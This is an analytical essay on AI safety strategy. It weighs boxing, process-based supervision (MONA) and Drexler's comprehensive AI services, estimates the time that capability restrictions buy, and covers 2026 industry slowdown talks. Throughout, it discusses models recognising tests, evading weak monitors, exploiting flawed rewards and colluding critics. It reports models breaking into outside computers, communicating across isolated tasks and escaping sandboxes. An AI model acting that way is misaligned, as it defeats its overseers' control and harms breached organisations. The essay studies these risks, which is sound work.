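A treacherous turn requires a goal that extends beyond the current task, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan, and an opportunity. Researchers can supply some of these artificially by training a harmful goal into a small model, telling it that people are testing it, and leaving a fake way out of its sandbox. This could show how the parts interact, but not whether ordinary training would produce the goal.

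The opportunity is the hardest part to supply because it has to be fake, for safety, but the system has to believe it is real. A weak model is easy to fool but may not plan well enough to take advantage of the opportunity, while a model strong enough to plan is more likely to notice the deception. The most informative system would be able to plan to deceive people but unable to recognise a well-made test. Nobody knows whether such systems exist or how long developers will have them before stronger ones arrive.

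A model's ability to plan and its ability to recognise tests need not improve at the same rate. Developers might keep a model better at planning than at recognising tests by leaving descriptions of AI evaluations out of its training data, or by giving it strong planning skills in a narrow field and little knowledge of how AI companies work. Such a model would be less like the general systems that companies release, so its behaviour would be weaker evidence of how those systems behave.

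## What the restrictions cost and how much time they buy

Restrictions that make an AI system safer or easier to study usually make it less useful. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up for safety. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes defines this tax for process-based training by imagining two teams. Team A must use the method, while Team B may do whatever produces the most powerful AI. The tax is the difference in power between their systems.

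Byrnes thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which were not very good at working things out or learning from mistakes. For systems powerful enough to transform the world, Byrnes expects a very large tax, possibly an infinite one, meaning that Team A's system could never do anything significant.

### Useful steps that an audit will not reward

Byrnes bases his estimate on three kinds of useful step that an auditor cannot recognise. He assumes that training works perfectly, so the system's only goal is to get the best score for its next proposal.

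Some steps make sense only to someone who knows the project well. Suppose the aircraft system's email to the bolt supplier matters because the system found a weakness in the wing 200 steps earlier. An auditor who doesn't know about the weakness will score the email no higher than a dozen other questions for suppliers, so the system has no reason to act on what it found. Byrnes expects such a project to go much worse than if the auditor had done all the work alone, unless each audit repeats a large part of the project.

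Auditors also cannot tell what the system needs to find out. In the lidar project, the system could win approval by asking to buy a standard whose contents it already knew. The system may also be confused about something the auditor finds obvious, because the auditor has a lifetime of experience and more time to spend on that step. A question about it might look pointless in an audit, so the system might never ask, even when the confusion is blocking its work. Tools that showed what the system knew would solve this problem, but the method is supposed to work without them.

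Third, the restrictions block good moves that people do not understand. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Byrnes quotes professional commentators who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing as AlphaGo did. An overseer scoring each move in advance would have given move 37 a low score. On this view, step-by-step approval prevents a system from acting on any understanding of the world that its supervisors lack. Long audits with help from other AI systems would reduce the problem but not remove it.

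One commentator on the method pointed out that organisations already accept a similar loss. Managers who insist on understanding everything their staff do may waste most of the potential of their most capable people, but they often decide that the alternative is worse. Byrnes replied that no employee works like a system trained on audits, because even a lazy employee cares a little about the results. The loss could therefore be greater for AI than experience with people suggests.

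Byrnes is less certain than the word "infinite" implies. The argument assumes AI that learns somewhat like a brain, and Byrnes worries that all three complaints may have good answers.

### The case that the cost is bearable

Farquhar and colleagues agree that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA. But they think MONA could produce strongly superhuman performance, and do not accept that it would keep a system at or below its overseer's level.

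A system can learn to do better than an expert even if its overseer scores each step by how well the expert could carry on from there. Suppose a job would take the expert ten hours. The system might find a one-hour step that leaves the expert only seven hours of work, saving two hours, and could then look for another such step. This works only if the overseer can tell that seven hours remain, and Byrnes doubts that an overseer far from the details could. The dispute is about whether good steps remain easy to recognise deep into a long project. MONA's experiments with language models don't settle it, because they had only two steps per task.

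Farquhar and colleagues also question whether incomprehensible moves are worth having. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may just exploit the flaw, and people may not be able to tell which. Suppose 95 out of 100 such strategies are improvements worth $1 million each and the other five exploit flaws in the reward. Giving up all 100 saves money only if those five would cost more than $19 million each on average. Exploiting a flawed reward would rarely cost that much on a shop's website, but it could on a power grid.

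For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against training existing systems with MONA. Those systems could do only limited harm, so developers had more to gain from improving their monitoring and patching the reward whenever they noticed bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say patching requires that someone notices the problem, and that the designers can fix it without breaking the system and can switch the system off and replace it, all before serious damage occurs. They expect these conditions to fail as systems improve, especially once models seem able to copy themselves. They want researchers to study MONA before then, so that developers will know its drawbacks by the time they need it.

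They make an exception when a safety property is so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a system to evade it, so MONA may be worth using in such cases despite its drawbacks, even for current systems.

The advice depends on conditions that had changed by late 2026. Models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and Anthropic did not discover a January incident until August, so developers can no longer assume they will notice a problem quickly. But these incidents don't show that MONA would have prevented them, and some began with a box that someone had left open.

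Restricting a system to a small set of actions can also make it less useful. Farquhar and colleagues think it is sensible to allow only low-risk actions when people know which actions are risky, such as when a system manages a data centre's workload within fixed limits. In less structured work, a system can usually do the same thing in many ways. If a developer forbids a computer-using agent to delete files, for example, the agent could still overwrite a file with blank text. Forbidding every action that could destroy data would rule out most of the editing that people want the agent to do.

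### Turning a loss of ability into months

A loss of ability can also be expressed as the time until a restricted system can do what an unrestricted one does now. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

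If H₀ is the time horizon today, the horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/3.6).

Suppose a restriction divides the achievable task length by *k*. The restricted system reaches today's unrestricted level when 2^(t/3.6) = *k*, which gives

t = 3.6 × log₂ *k* months.

A restriction with *k* = 4 would cut a 27-hour horizon to 6.75 hours and put the system 7.2 months behind. With *k* = 10, the horizon would be 2.7 hours and the delay about 12 months. Nobody has measured *k* for boxing or MONA on long tasks, so these values are only illustrations.

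The table also gives the delay for a slower and a faster rate of progress.

| Task length divided by | Delay if length doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 14 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months | 12 months |

A fixed restriction delays progress once and does not slow it afterwards. The restricted system's time horizon starts lower but still doubles every 3.6 months. Longer delays therefore require much more severe restrictions. A five-year delay would need *k* to be about 100,000, which would reduce a 27-hour horizon to about one second.

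### How far to trust the arithmetic

The formula assumes that *k* stays the same as systems improve. Byrnes expects the disadvantage of the restrictions to grow from almost nothing to an enormous amount, in which case the delay would grow and might never end. The recommendation to shorten MONA's steps as systems become more dangerous also suggests that *k* would rise. But *k* could fall if overseers became better at judging long steps.

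The formula also assumes that restricted and unrestricted systems improve at the same rate. This is doubtful if developers use AI to build its successors, because a company that restricts its AI would have a weaker research assistant and fall further behind each month. It would probably also earn less from its products and have less to spend on computing.

The rate may change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this thoroughly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most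 informative. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a tenfold restriction would buy six months instead of twelve.

Progress could also slow down. METR earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth per year, so this slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

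The estimated delay is fairly robust to errors in measuring how long the tasks take people. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as if it were exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and for failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A change of that size would put the delay for *k* = 4 between about 6.5 and 7.9 months. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplied all of them equally would leave the delay unchanged, because the formula uses only their ratio. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, which could distort the doubling time.

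Changing task length by the same factor can change difficulty by different amounts, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling in length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula is more reasonable for a restriction that cuts 27 hours to 2.7 than for one that cuts 30 minutes to three.

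More basically, these tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation predicted that on 1 September models would complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80% of the time, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If progress on real work is slower, the same restriction buys more time. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

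Finally, the formula measures only time. A restricted system that reaches a 27-hour horizon a year after an unrestricted one might also be safer, because its developers trained it differently. For someone mainly interested in safety, that difference could matter more than the delay.

### One developer or all of them

"Buying time" can mean delaying when one careful developer builds a powerful system, or delaying when every developer does. The formula gives the same number of months in both cases. If one company adopts a restriction with *k* = 4 and its rivals don't, it falls 7.2 months behind, and the first dangerous system arrives when it would have anyway. If all of them adopt it, the dangerous system arrives 7.2 months later and no company falls behind the others as a result.

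If only some developers join an agreement, the fastest developer outside it limits how much time the agreement gains. Suppose three companies adopt a restriction that delays them by 12 months, but a fourth, four months behind them, does not. The fourth company then reaches the dangerous level first, four months later than the other three would have without the restriction.

A developer with a lead can restrict its systems somewhat even if its competitors don't. With a lead of *L* months, it can reduce its achievable task length by a factor of up to 2^(L/3.6) before anyone overtakes it. That factor is about 3.2 for a six-month lead and 1.8 for a three-month lead. The developer could use that margin for safety work, but the world gets no extra time unless the work also helps the developers behind it or changes what they do.

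Even a single developer loses time when it stops work to repair its containment. If OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 stopped progress completely, it caused about the same delay as a restriction that shortens achievable tasks by 7%.

### The rivals who do not build a box

One objection to oracles is that even a perfect box around one system does nothing to stop other people from building systems without boxes. In an online discussion, a participant who had written about this objection complained that popular debate concentrated on whether anyone could contain a superintelligence. The participant had also looked at four academic papers on confinement from 2010 to 2016, including the one by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and found only discussion of whether containment was feasible. Readers could easily conclude that a secure box would be enough.

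Another participant replied that the researchers who had made useful progress on oracles already knew this. The participant said they all wanted a safe oracle so that they could quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to determine what happens next. The oracle might, for example, help its owners solve alignment or prevent others from building dangerous systems. The participant admitted that this claim was hard to check, because researchers in the 2010s could not put such a plan in an academic paper. It would have sounded too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe" to the public.

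If the reply is right, an oracle is useful only while its owners stay ahead. But the safer designs are slow. People must check a low-bandwidth oracle's answers one by one, and a counterfactual oracle learns only from the few answers that nobody reads. Owners with a six-month lead would have time for few questions that take three months to score. The plan also shifts much of the danger from the AI to whoever controls it, since a group that could stop every rival project would be very powerful even if its oracle worked perfectly.

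Using the oracle's work to help everyone would require less power. A method for aligning AI that took few extra resources to use might spread without anyone forcing it on others. But the oracle would have to solve a problem whose solution is hard to check, and boxed systems are best suited to work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs.

### Why narrowness postpones the problem but does not end it

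A commenter who replied to Barak and Edelman recommended that developers focus on narrow systems. This could significantly delay when alignment failures become fatal, and society could still get much of the benefit of AI without building systems that pursue goals over years.

The postponement would not last indefinitely, partly because the best way to judge an engineer's code is often to run it. With process feedback, reviewers only read the code, which works less well as the engineer becomes better than they are. The commenter therefore expected developers to feel increasing pressure to reward results, which would also reward tampering with the measurements. Their "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

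Narrow systems could also make people dependent on them. If AI becomes much better than people at short tasks, people will need AI to detect and contain bad behaviour by other AI. The AI used for this would have the same kind of training, so a widespread alignment failure could affect it too.

Whether developers would resist the pressure depends on who is harmed when a system misbehaves. Another participant in the discussion compared a misaligned system to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting. Both damage the business that relies on them, so companies already spend money to prevent them. If this comparison is right, many developers would accept restrictions out of self-interest.

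A third participant expected the harm to fall mostly on society, as with carbon emissions. Developers could train a system until the visible misbehaviour stopped, without knowing whether they had fixed the cause or taught the system to hide it. This would be cheap and would protect the company's reputation, but everyone would share the remaining risk. The incidents of 2026 partly support both views. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work and spent heavily on containment after their models caused trouble, but they were responding to failures they could see, and the third participant was worried about failures they couldn't.

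### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

The leading developers discussed slowing down together. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a July statement in which senior employees at several of the companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

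Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They sued under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making certain agreements that harm customers. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the central allegation is that the companies publicly agreed to "pace the frontier". The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition.

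According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If a court accepted this distinction, each developer could lawfully bear all the disadvantages of its own restrictions, but a private agreement that delayed the danger for everyone could be illegal. The complaint's lead lawyer also argued on safety grounds that private agreements between powerful companies are a poor way to control a technology that could kill everyone.

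Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote in the essay that the government should mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible, and suggested "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. He and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can improve and publish their own containment methods without an agreement, but a promise to hold back only if others do the same requires one.

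Amodei's waiver had little political support. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation but said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar". According to Huamani, Trump's administration wanted American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

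Federal rules would make a private agreement unnecessary, because the government would impose the same restrictions on every company. But American rules would not directly bind developers abroad. If the strongest foreign developer were six months behind, rules that delayed American companies by a year would postpone the first dangerous system by only six months, and a foreign developer would build it.

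## How the strategy compares with comprehensive AI services

Boxing gives up capability for safety, but Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could tightly limit every system and still get general capability from the whole collection. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

### Services, and the service that makes them

A service is a task, such as translating a page or steering a car, that a system performs for a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. It can call on other services, as a travel planner might call on a translator. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a small example in which one service models the world, another plans and a third makes decisions. Together these services can be very competent, although each has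 limited resources and pursues only a short-term goal.

Drexler separates developing a system from using it. Developers train and test a translation program, then release a version that stays fixed until the next release. The program doesn't need to be able to build or improve translation programs. A capable AI doesn't have to keep changing itself, though it's easy to assume otherwise because people learn and work with the same brain. Drexler points out that an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

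Learning in one place also has practical advantages. A situation that one driver would meet once in a thousand years comes up about twice a week in a fleet of 100,000 self-driving cars. Developers can collect these cases, train a better version and test it before sending it to every car.

In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from a service that develops new services. When a client needs something that no existing service can do, development services interpret the request, propose designs, and train and test a new system. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). People often imagine AGI as a single agent that can do almost anything and rewrite itself.

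If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, and each task it takes over speeds up work on the rest. This could lead to superhuman capability without an AGI agent, because the improvement happens across a field of research rather than inside one machine. Drexler concluded that this process could produce AGI agents but would not need them. He expected superhuman services to come first, or thought that they readily could, and thought that agents would then add little practical value.

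The slides describe CAIS as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Drexler thought developers were already working this way and advised them to continue, since people are more likely to follow safety advice that doesn't slow them down. Boxing requires developers to make a sacrifice that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How a service stays within its task

Even without understanding how a neural network works inside, developers can know some of what it cannot do. It can't use information that was missing from its training and inputs unless it can infer that information, and nobody could infer an encyclopedia article from physics alone. It also can't pass on information it doesn't have, so withholding information from one component limits the components that depend on it, even if they communicate in a code that people can't read.

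Developers can also supply an ability through an outside service. If a design system can call a good physics simulator, and its training penalises wasted computation, there is little pressure for it to develop its own. People can then monitor its calls to outside services. Drexler gives the example of a system for organising food production that starts consulting services on how to make neurotoxins.

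Much of this would suit a boxed system too, but Drexler did not think a bounded task required limited knowledge. To translate well, a translation program may need to know history, chemistry and what people find funny, but it still only turns one text into another. Hubinger's STEM AI would be safer because it knows nothing about people, so it could not translate well. Drexler's translator can know a great deal about people because its training rewards it only for translating.

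He also argued that harder optimisation keeps a system closer to its task, because anything else wastes computation. Well-optimised parts of a development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a good argument against behaviour that takes a lot of computation and doesn't help with the task, but harmful behaviour can take little computation or help with the task. A translator could change one word with almost no extra computation, and a system that has to pass a test may save effort by stealing the answers. In 2026, Anthropic's models were given bounded exercises but used unbounded means, breaking into other organisations' computers.

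### Drexler's chapter on boxing

In the report's chapter "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", Drexler expected many groups to do AI research with many different tools, so there would always be more AI capability outside any particular box than inside it. He therefore thought the usual picture of a powerful AI in the box and only people outside was an idealisation. If one system looked dangerous, people could use others of similar ability to check and contain it.

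Boxing a particular system may still be useful. The disagreement is about who guards the box. A person alone may be unable to contain a superhuman system, but has a better chance with help from an equally capable AI, provided that AI can be trusted.

Drexler agreed that people should learn from weaker systems, and thought they would do so in the ordinary course of research. Engineers ran low-power nuclear chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion, and small aircraft crashed before large ones. Similarly, he expected developers to see many smaller surprises before AI could produce an enormous one. The analogy works for accidents but is less reassuring about a treacherous turn, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, could hide its faults until it is more capable.

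Another chapter describes an approach closer to boxing. In its scenario, developers have an opaque system that is very good at building AI, but they don't trust it. They could return to earlier saved versions, repeat the development with variations, and make the resulting systems compete to produce the smallest program that learns well. A small enough program would have no room for knowledge of geography or chemistry, or for a plan that depended on such knowledge. Developers could then train the program on material they chose. They would use the risky systems only to make a product whose size and performance they could measure.

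### The main differences

| | Boxing and restricted action spaces | CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| What developers restrict | A system's channels, actions, knowledge and running time | Each service's task, resources and inputs |
| Where general capability comes from | Mostly from later systems with fewer restrictions | From combining services and developing new ones |
| How long the restriction lasts | Until people know how to handle stronger systems | Permanently, even for superhuman services |
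| What feedback developers use | Answers they can check, or approval before results are known | Whatever suits the task, including results from use |
| What happens if one system is misaligned | The box limits what it can do | Other services compete with it, criticise it and monitor it |
| What competition does | Less restricted rivals may overtake | Favours services, in Drexler's view, but also manipulative ones |

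The difference in feedback matters because Drexler let developers train a service with ordinary reinforcement learning and upgrade it using results from deployment. A service with a flawed reward could therefore learn the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent, though a short task allows fewer of them.

Drexler proposed changing how developers train advisers. An adviser rewarded for results gains when the client accepts its advice, so it has a reason to manipulate the client. He suggested rewarding it for the result conditional on the client taking the advice. In the example below, an adviser can offer an honest plan or a weaker one with flattering claims attached.

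| | Chance that the client accepts | Value if accepted | Score for results | Score given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Flattering plan | 90% | 80 | 72 | 80 |

Unlike the first method of scoring, which favours flattery, the second favours the better plan, but it still rewards an adviser that interferes with how people measure the plan's value. Customers might also undo the benefit by choosing whichever adviser they find most appealing. Drexler foresaw this problem and compared it to news stories that spread because they attract attention, whether or not they are true.

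He was less worried that competition would force people to hand over control of major decisions. Missile defence and financial trading reward speed, so people will let machines act there. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a list of excellent options, from which even a leader in a hurry could choose. This is convincing for a decision that comes up once a month, but a large company also makes thousands of smaller decisions a day, and together they may matter as much as its strategy.

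### Designing a pump under each approach

Drexler worked through engineering design in some detail because it seems to need all the abilities that make AI dangerous. A design system must understand the world, make plans and talk to people. He divided the work among several services, much as engineering firms already divide it among people.

A client might want a solar-powered pump for a village well. One service discusses the request and any sketches with the client, then writes an informal description. Another turns this into exact requirements, such as the depth of the well and the litres needed per hour. A third generates, simulates and scores designs, perhaps 10,000 of them before the client sees five, and can reuse parts of earlier designs from a shared library. Other services look for hazards and predict what the client would dislike. Once people are using the pumps, developers collect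 fault reports and use them to upgrade the design service.

With a boxed system, engineers would talk to the client and write the requirements themselves. They would give the system a simulator and stored data on materials, and accept only a design file in a fixed format. If they used process feedback, they would score each step before anyone built the pump, based on how sensible the step looked. They would reset the system after the job, and it would never receive information about what happened to its design.

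The approaches differ most when a design fails later. If a seal wears out after two years, the engineers running the boxed system can judge seals more strictly in future, but they don't use the failure itself as a reward signal. CAIS developers can train directly on thousands of fault reports, which should improve the pumps faster. But if they count only complaints from the first year, the service may learn to choose seals that fail soon after that year ends.

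A design service with a harmful goal would also face different obstacles. In the box, it could act only through the design file, so safety would depend on how well the engineers checked that file. Under CAIS, its design would have to beat rival designs and pass review by several critics, but the service that talks to the client would have many chances to influence them. Developers could combine these protections. Generating and simulating designs needs no live connection, so the design service could run in a box while other services dealt with the client.

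### Whether the critics would collude

Using AI to check AI fails if the systems cooperate to deceive people. Drexler thought such collusion would be fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many systems with different training, information and roles, especially if they keep no memory of earlier questions and a single honest critic can expose the deception. Developers already have reasons to prefer many different systems, since varied proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

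The benefit depends heavily on how different the critics are. If five critics each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a false answer, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If all five are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 50%. Giving the copies different instructions may help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be independent. Keeping the critics apart also takes work, as OpenAI found when its models communicated between supposedly isolated tasks.

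### What CAIS leaves unsolved

CAIS makes dangerous agents easier to create, because a service that can build any AI system can build such an agent for anyone who asks. Drexler did not claim that services would make AI safe, and he thought somebody would probably create a dangerous agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that people would by then have superhuman security services that had searched for possible attacks and prepared defences with far more resources than a new agent could gather. This requires people to build the defences before anyone creates such an agent.

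Criminals could use services too, and companies could use them to make products more addictive. A group of services might also start to behave like an agent without being designed to. Drexler acknowledged that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and called for research into which combinations are risky. This is a large gap in the argument, because the limits in CAIS apply to each service and the behaviour that matters may come from the group as a whole.

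### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

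Many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. To write the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise that impression along the way. It is hard to see how services could split this work between them. Ngo accepted that an AGI might have separate modules, but expected modules that a system learns for itself to work much better than ones whose roles people have to specify or understand. CAIS requires people to know what each service is for. Without that requirement, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and calling something a service would have no bearing on its safety.

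Something must also combine the services. An overseer that could do this for any new task would need broad knowledge, long-range plans and authority over the other services. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services as well, which again raises the question of whether its work can be divided without losing too much. Almost the same question applies to MONA, because its overseer must be able to recognise a good step in the middle of a long project.

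Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. Its services might then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. A later commenter added that an agent told to make money would be valuable to its owner even if services met all the needs of the productive economy. That is a fair reply to the claim that agents offer little of value, because whoever decides whether to build one will consider its value to themselves.

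Finally, Ngo thought that unified agents would eventually overtake systems of services, so researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first. If agents posed a 50% risk and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine-tenths would remove 4.5. Ngo was less confident about this argument, which assumes that agents are much more dangerous than services and that both kinds of research are about equally likely to succeed.

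### One general model for many tasks

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers have since come to rely on foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks at little extra cost. A critic who returned to CAIS in 2023 still agreed with much of it but thought it gave the impression that developers would train a separate system for each task, starting with the cheapest.

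The critic used invented figures to show why this matters. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion, and progress is gradual. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost only about $1.1 trillion, so automation would arrive suddenly. Only a few companies could afford the general model, which might make the industry easier to supervise. But most services would be built on the same few models and could share their faults, so the services that critique and monitor other systems in Drexler's proposal might have the same weaknesses as the systems they check.

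Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. But he argued that general ability makes it easier to give a system a focused role. His report had already described a translator that combined wide knowledge with a narrow task.

That translator could only return text, but a general model with a command line can do anything its abilities and permissions allow, whatever role its instructions describe. Developers therefore have to limit what it does with sandboxes, permissions and monitors, which makes CAIS more dependent on boxing than it was in 2019.

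### Roles instead of systems

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler adapted the idea to general models. He described an organisation in which people supply a goal as a prompt, several models propose plans, and other models criticise them. People use this advice to choose a plan. Separate agents carry it out in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

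The divisions are between roles, and one very capable general model could fill all of them. Safety therefore depends on nobody letting one process choose the goal, make the plan, carry it out and report on its own success. It no longer depends on any system being narrow. Plans must also be in a form that a separate system can follow, which makes it easier for people to read them and reject poorly explained ones. Drexler thought a single agent was fine for driving a car or playing a board game, and recommended dividing the roles for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

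One reader asked whether such an organisation would be fast enough to stop a hostile AI, or cheap enough for ordinary business. Another replied that AI could do most of the checking, and guessed that this would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. A company might pay for the extra hardware where a mistake could bankrupt it, but probably not for routine work. Letting AI do the checking also removes some of the human judgement that the arrangement was meant to protect.

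The first reader also worried that an organisation could go wrong even if every part was mostly well behaved, because each part would benefit from a larger budget. The other reader replied that people would stop using any model they caught lying. This doesn't address the objection, since a department can ask for more money every year without lying.

### Drexler's later claims

By early 2026, Drexler believed that AI was developing as he had predicted. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, describes systems with many components as dominant and their coordination as central. In his view, what companies call agents mostly organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. He also argued that people can get trustworthy results from components they don't fully trust, if the components check one another and none is critical.

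His evidence for the trend is a February 2024 post from Berkeley's AI research group reporting that leading results increasingly came from systems with several components. The post was already nearly two years old, and having several components is a weak test. A general model with a search engine and a program for running code passes this test, but it may still plan and carry out a whole project by itself.

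*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) more usefully classifies such systems by where control lies. In most current agents, a trained model writes text and a separate program, the runtime, turns that text into actions. The runtime also stores memory, sets permissions and determines when the agent stops. The paper calls these Cartesian agents, after Descartes's division between mind and body, and compares them with two alternatives.

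| | Who or what controls action | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly people and institutions | Help with planning and checking, without a system that keeps acting by itself | People may be persuaded, badly advised or too trusting |
| Cartesian agents | The model and the runtime together | Developers can add tools quickly and record or block actions | Small changes to the runtime can change behaviour, and errors build up over long tasks |
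| Integrated agents | Mostly the trained system itself | Should act more reliably where it gets plenty of feedback | People find it harder to limit or inspect |

The paper uses "boxed cognition" as another name for bounded services and gives CAIS as an example. This combines two ideas that Drexler kept separate, but in both, the authority to act stays outside the model. The analysis also implies that a model may look weak in testing only because its runtime suits it badly, in which case a minor repair can greatly increase its ability. A boxed system that researchers believe is weak may therefore be a strong one with poor tools.

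### How the prediction has fared

Drexler was right about a good deal. Progress has come from an industry that uses AI throughout its research, rather than from a single program rewriting itself in isolation. Companies run enormous numbers of copies of their models, and they train new versions centrally before releasing them. Software engineers also describe AI in terms much like his. *Agentic Services Computing* (2025) describes agents that developers package as services, with published descriptions of what they do and limits on what they may run. But some of these services act before a user asks them to, unlike a translation program that waits to be given a page.

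The claim that general agents would offer no compelling value has fared worse. Open-ended tasks include much of the most valuable work, and the leading companies now compete to build general models that can do it. Developers still have reasons to avoid agents for simple work. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to start with the simplest solution and keep agents for open-ended tasks. The paper also rules out an agent where a fixed procedure works well enough, where nobody can verify the result, or where the agent's actions are irreversible or high-stakes.

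In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, many agents shared a bounded task and a separate program checked the proof, which is close to the organisation Drexler described. But the agents ran on a general-purpose model, so each still had general abilities even though the work was divided.

Almost any AI that works for a client fits the definition of a service, so asking whether such agents are services can hardly settle whether the prediction was right. Ngo warned in 2019 that "service" might prove as vague as "AGI". A better test is whether developers can tell in advance what each component is unable to do. They could for the translation programs of 2019 but can't for general models that find their own ways out of hardened virtual machines, so the prediction has done badly on the point that matters most for safety.

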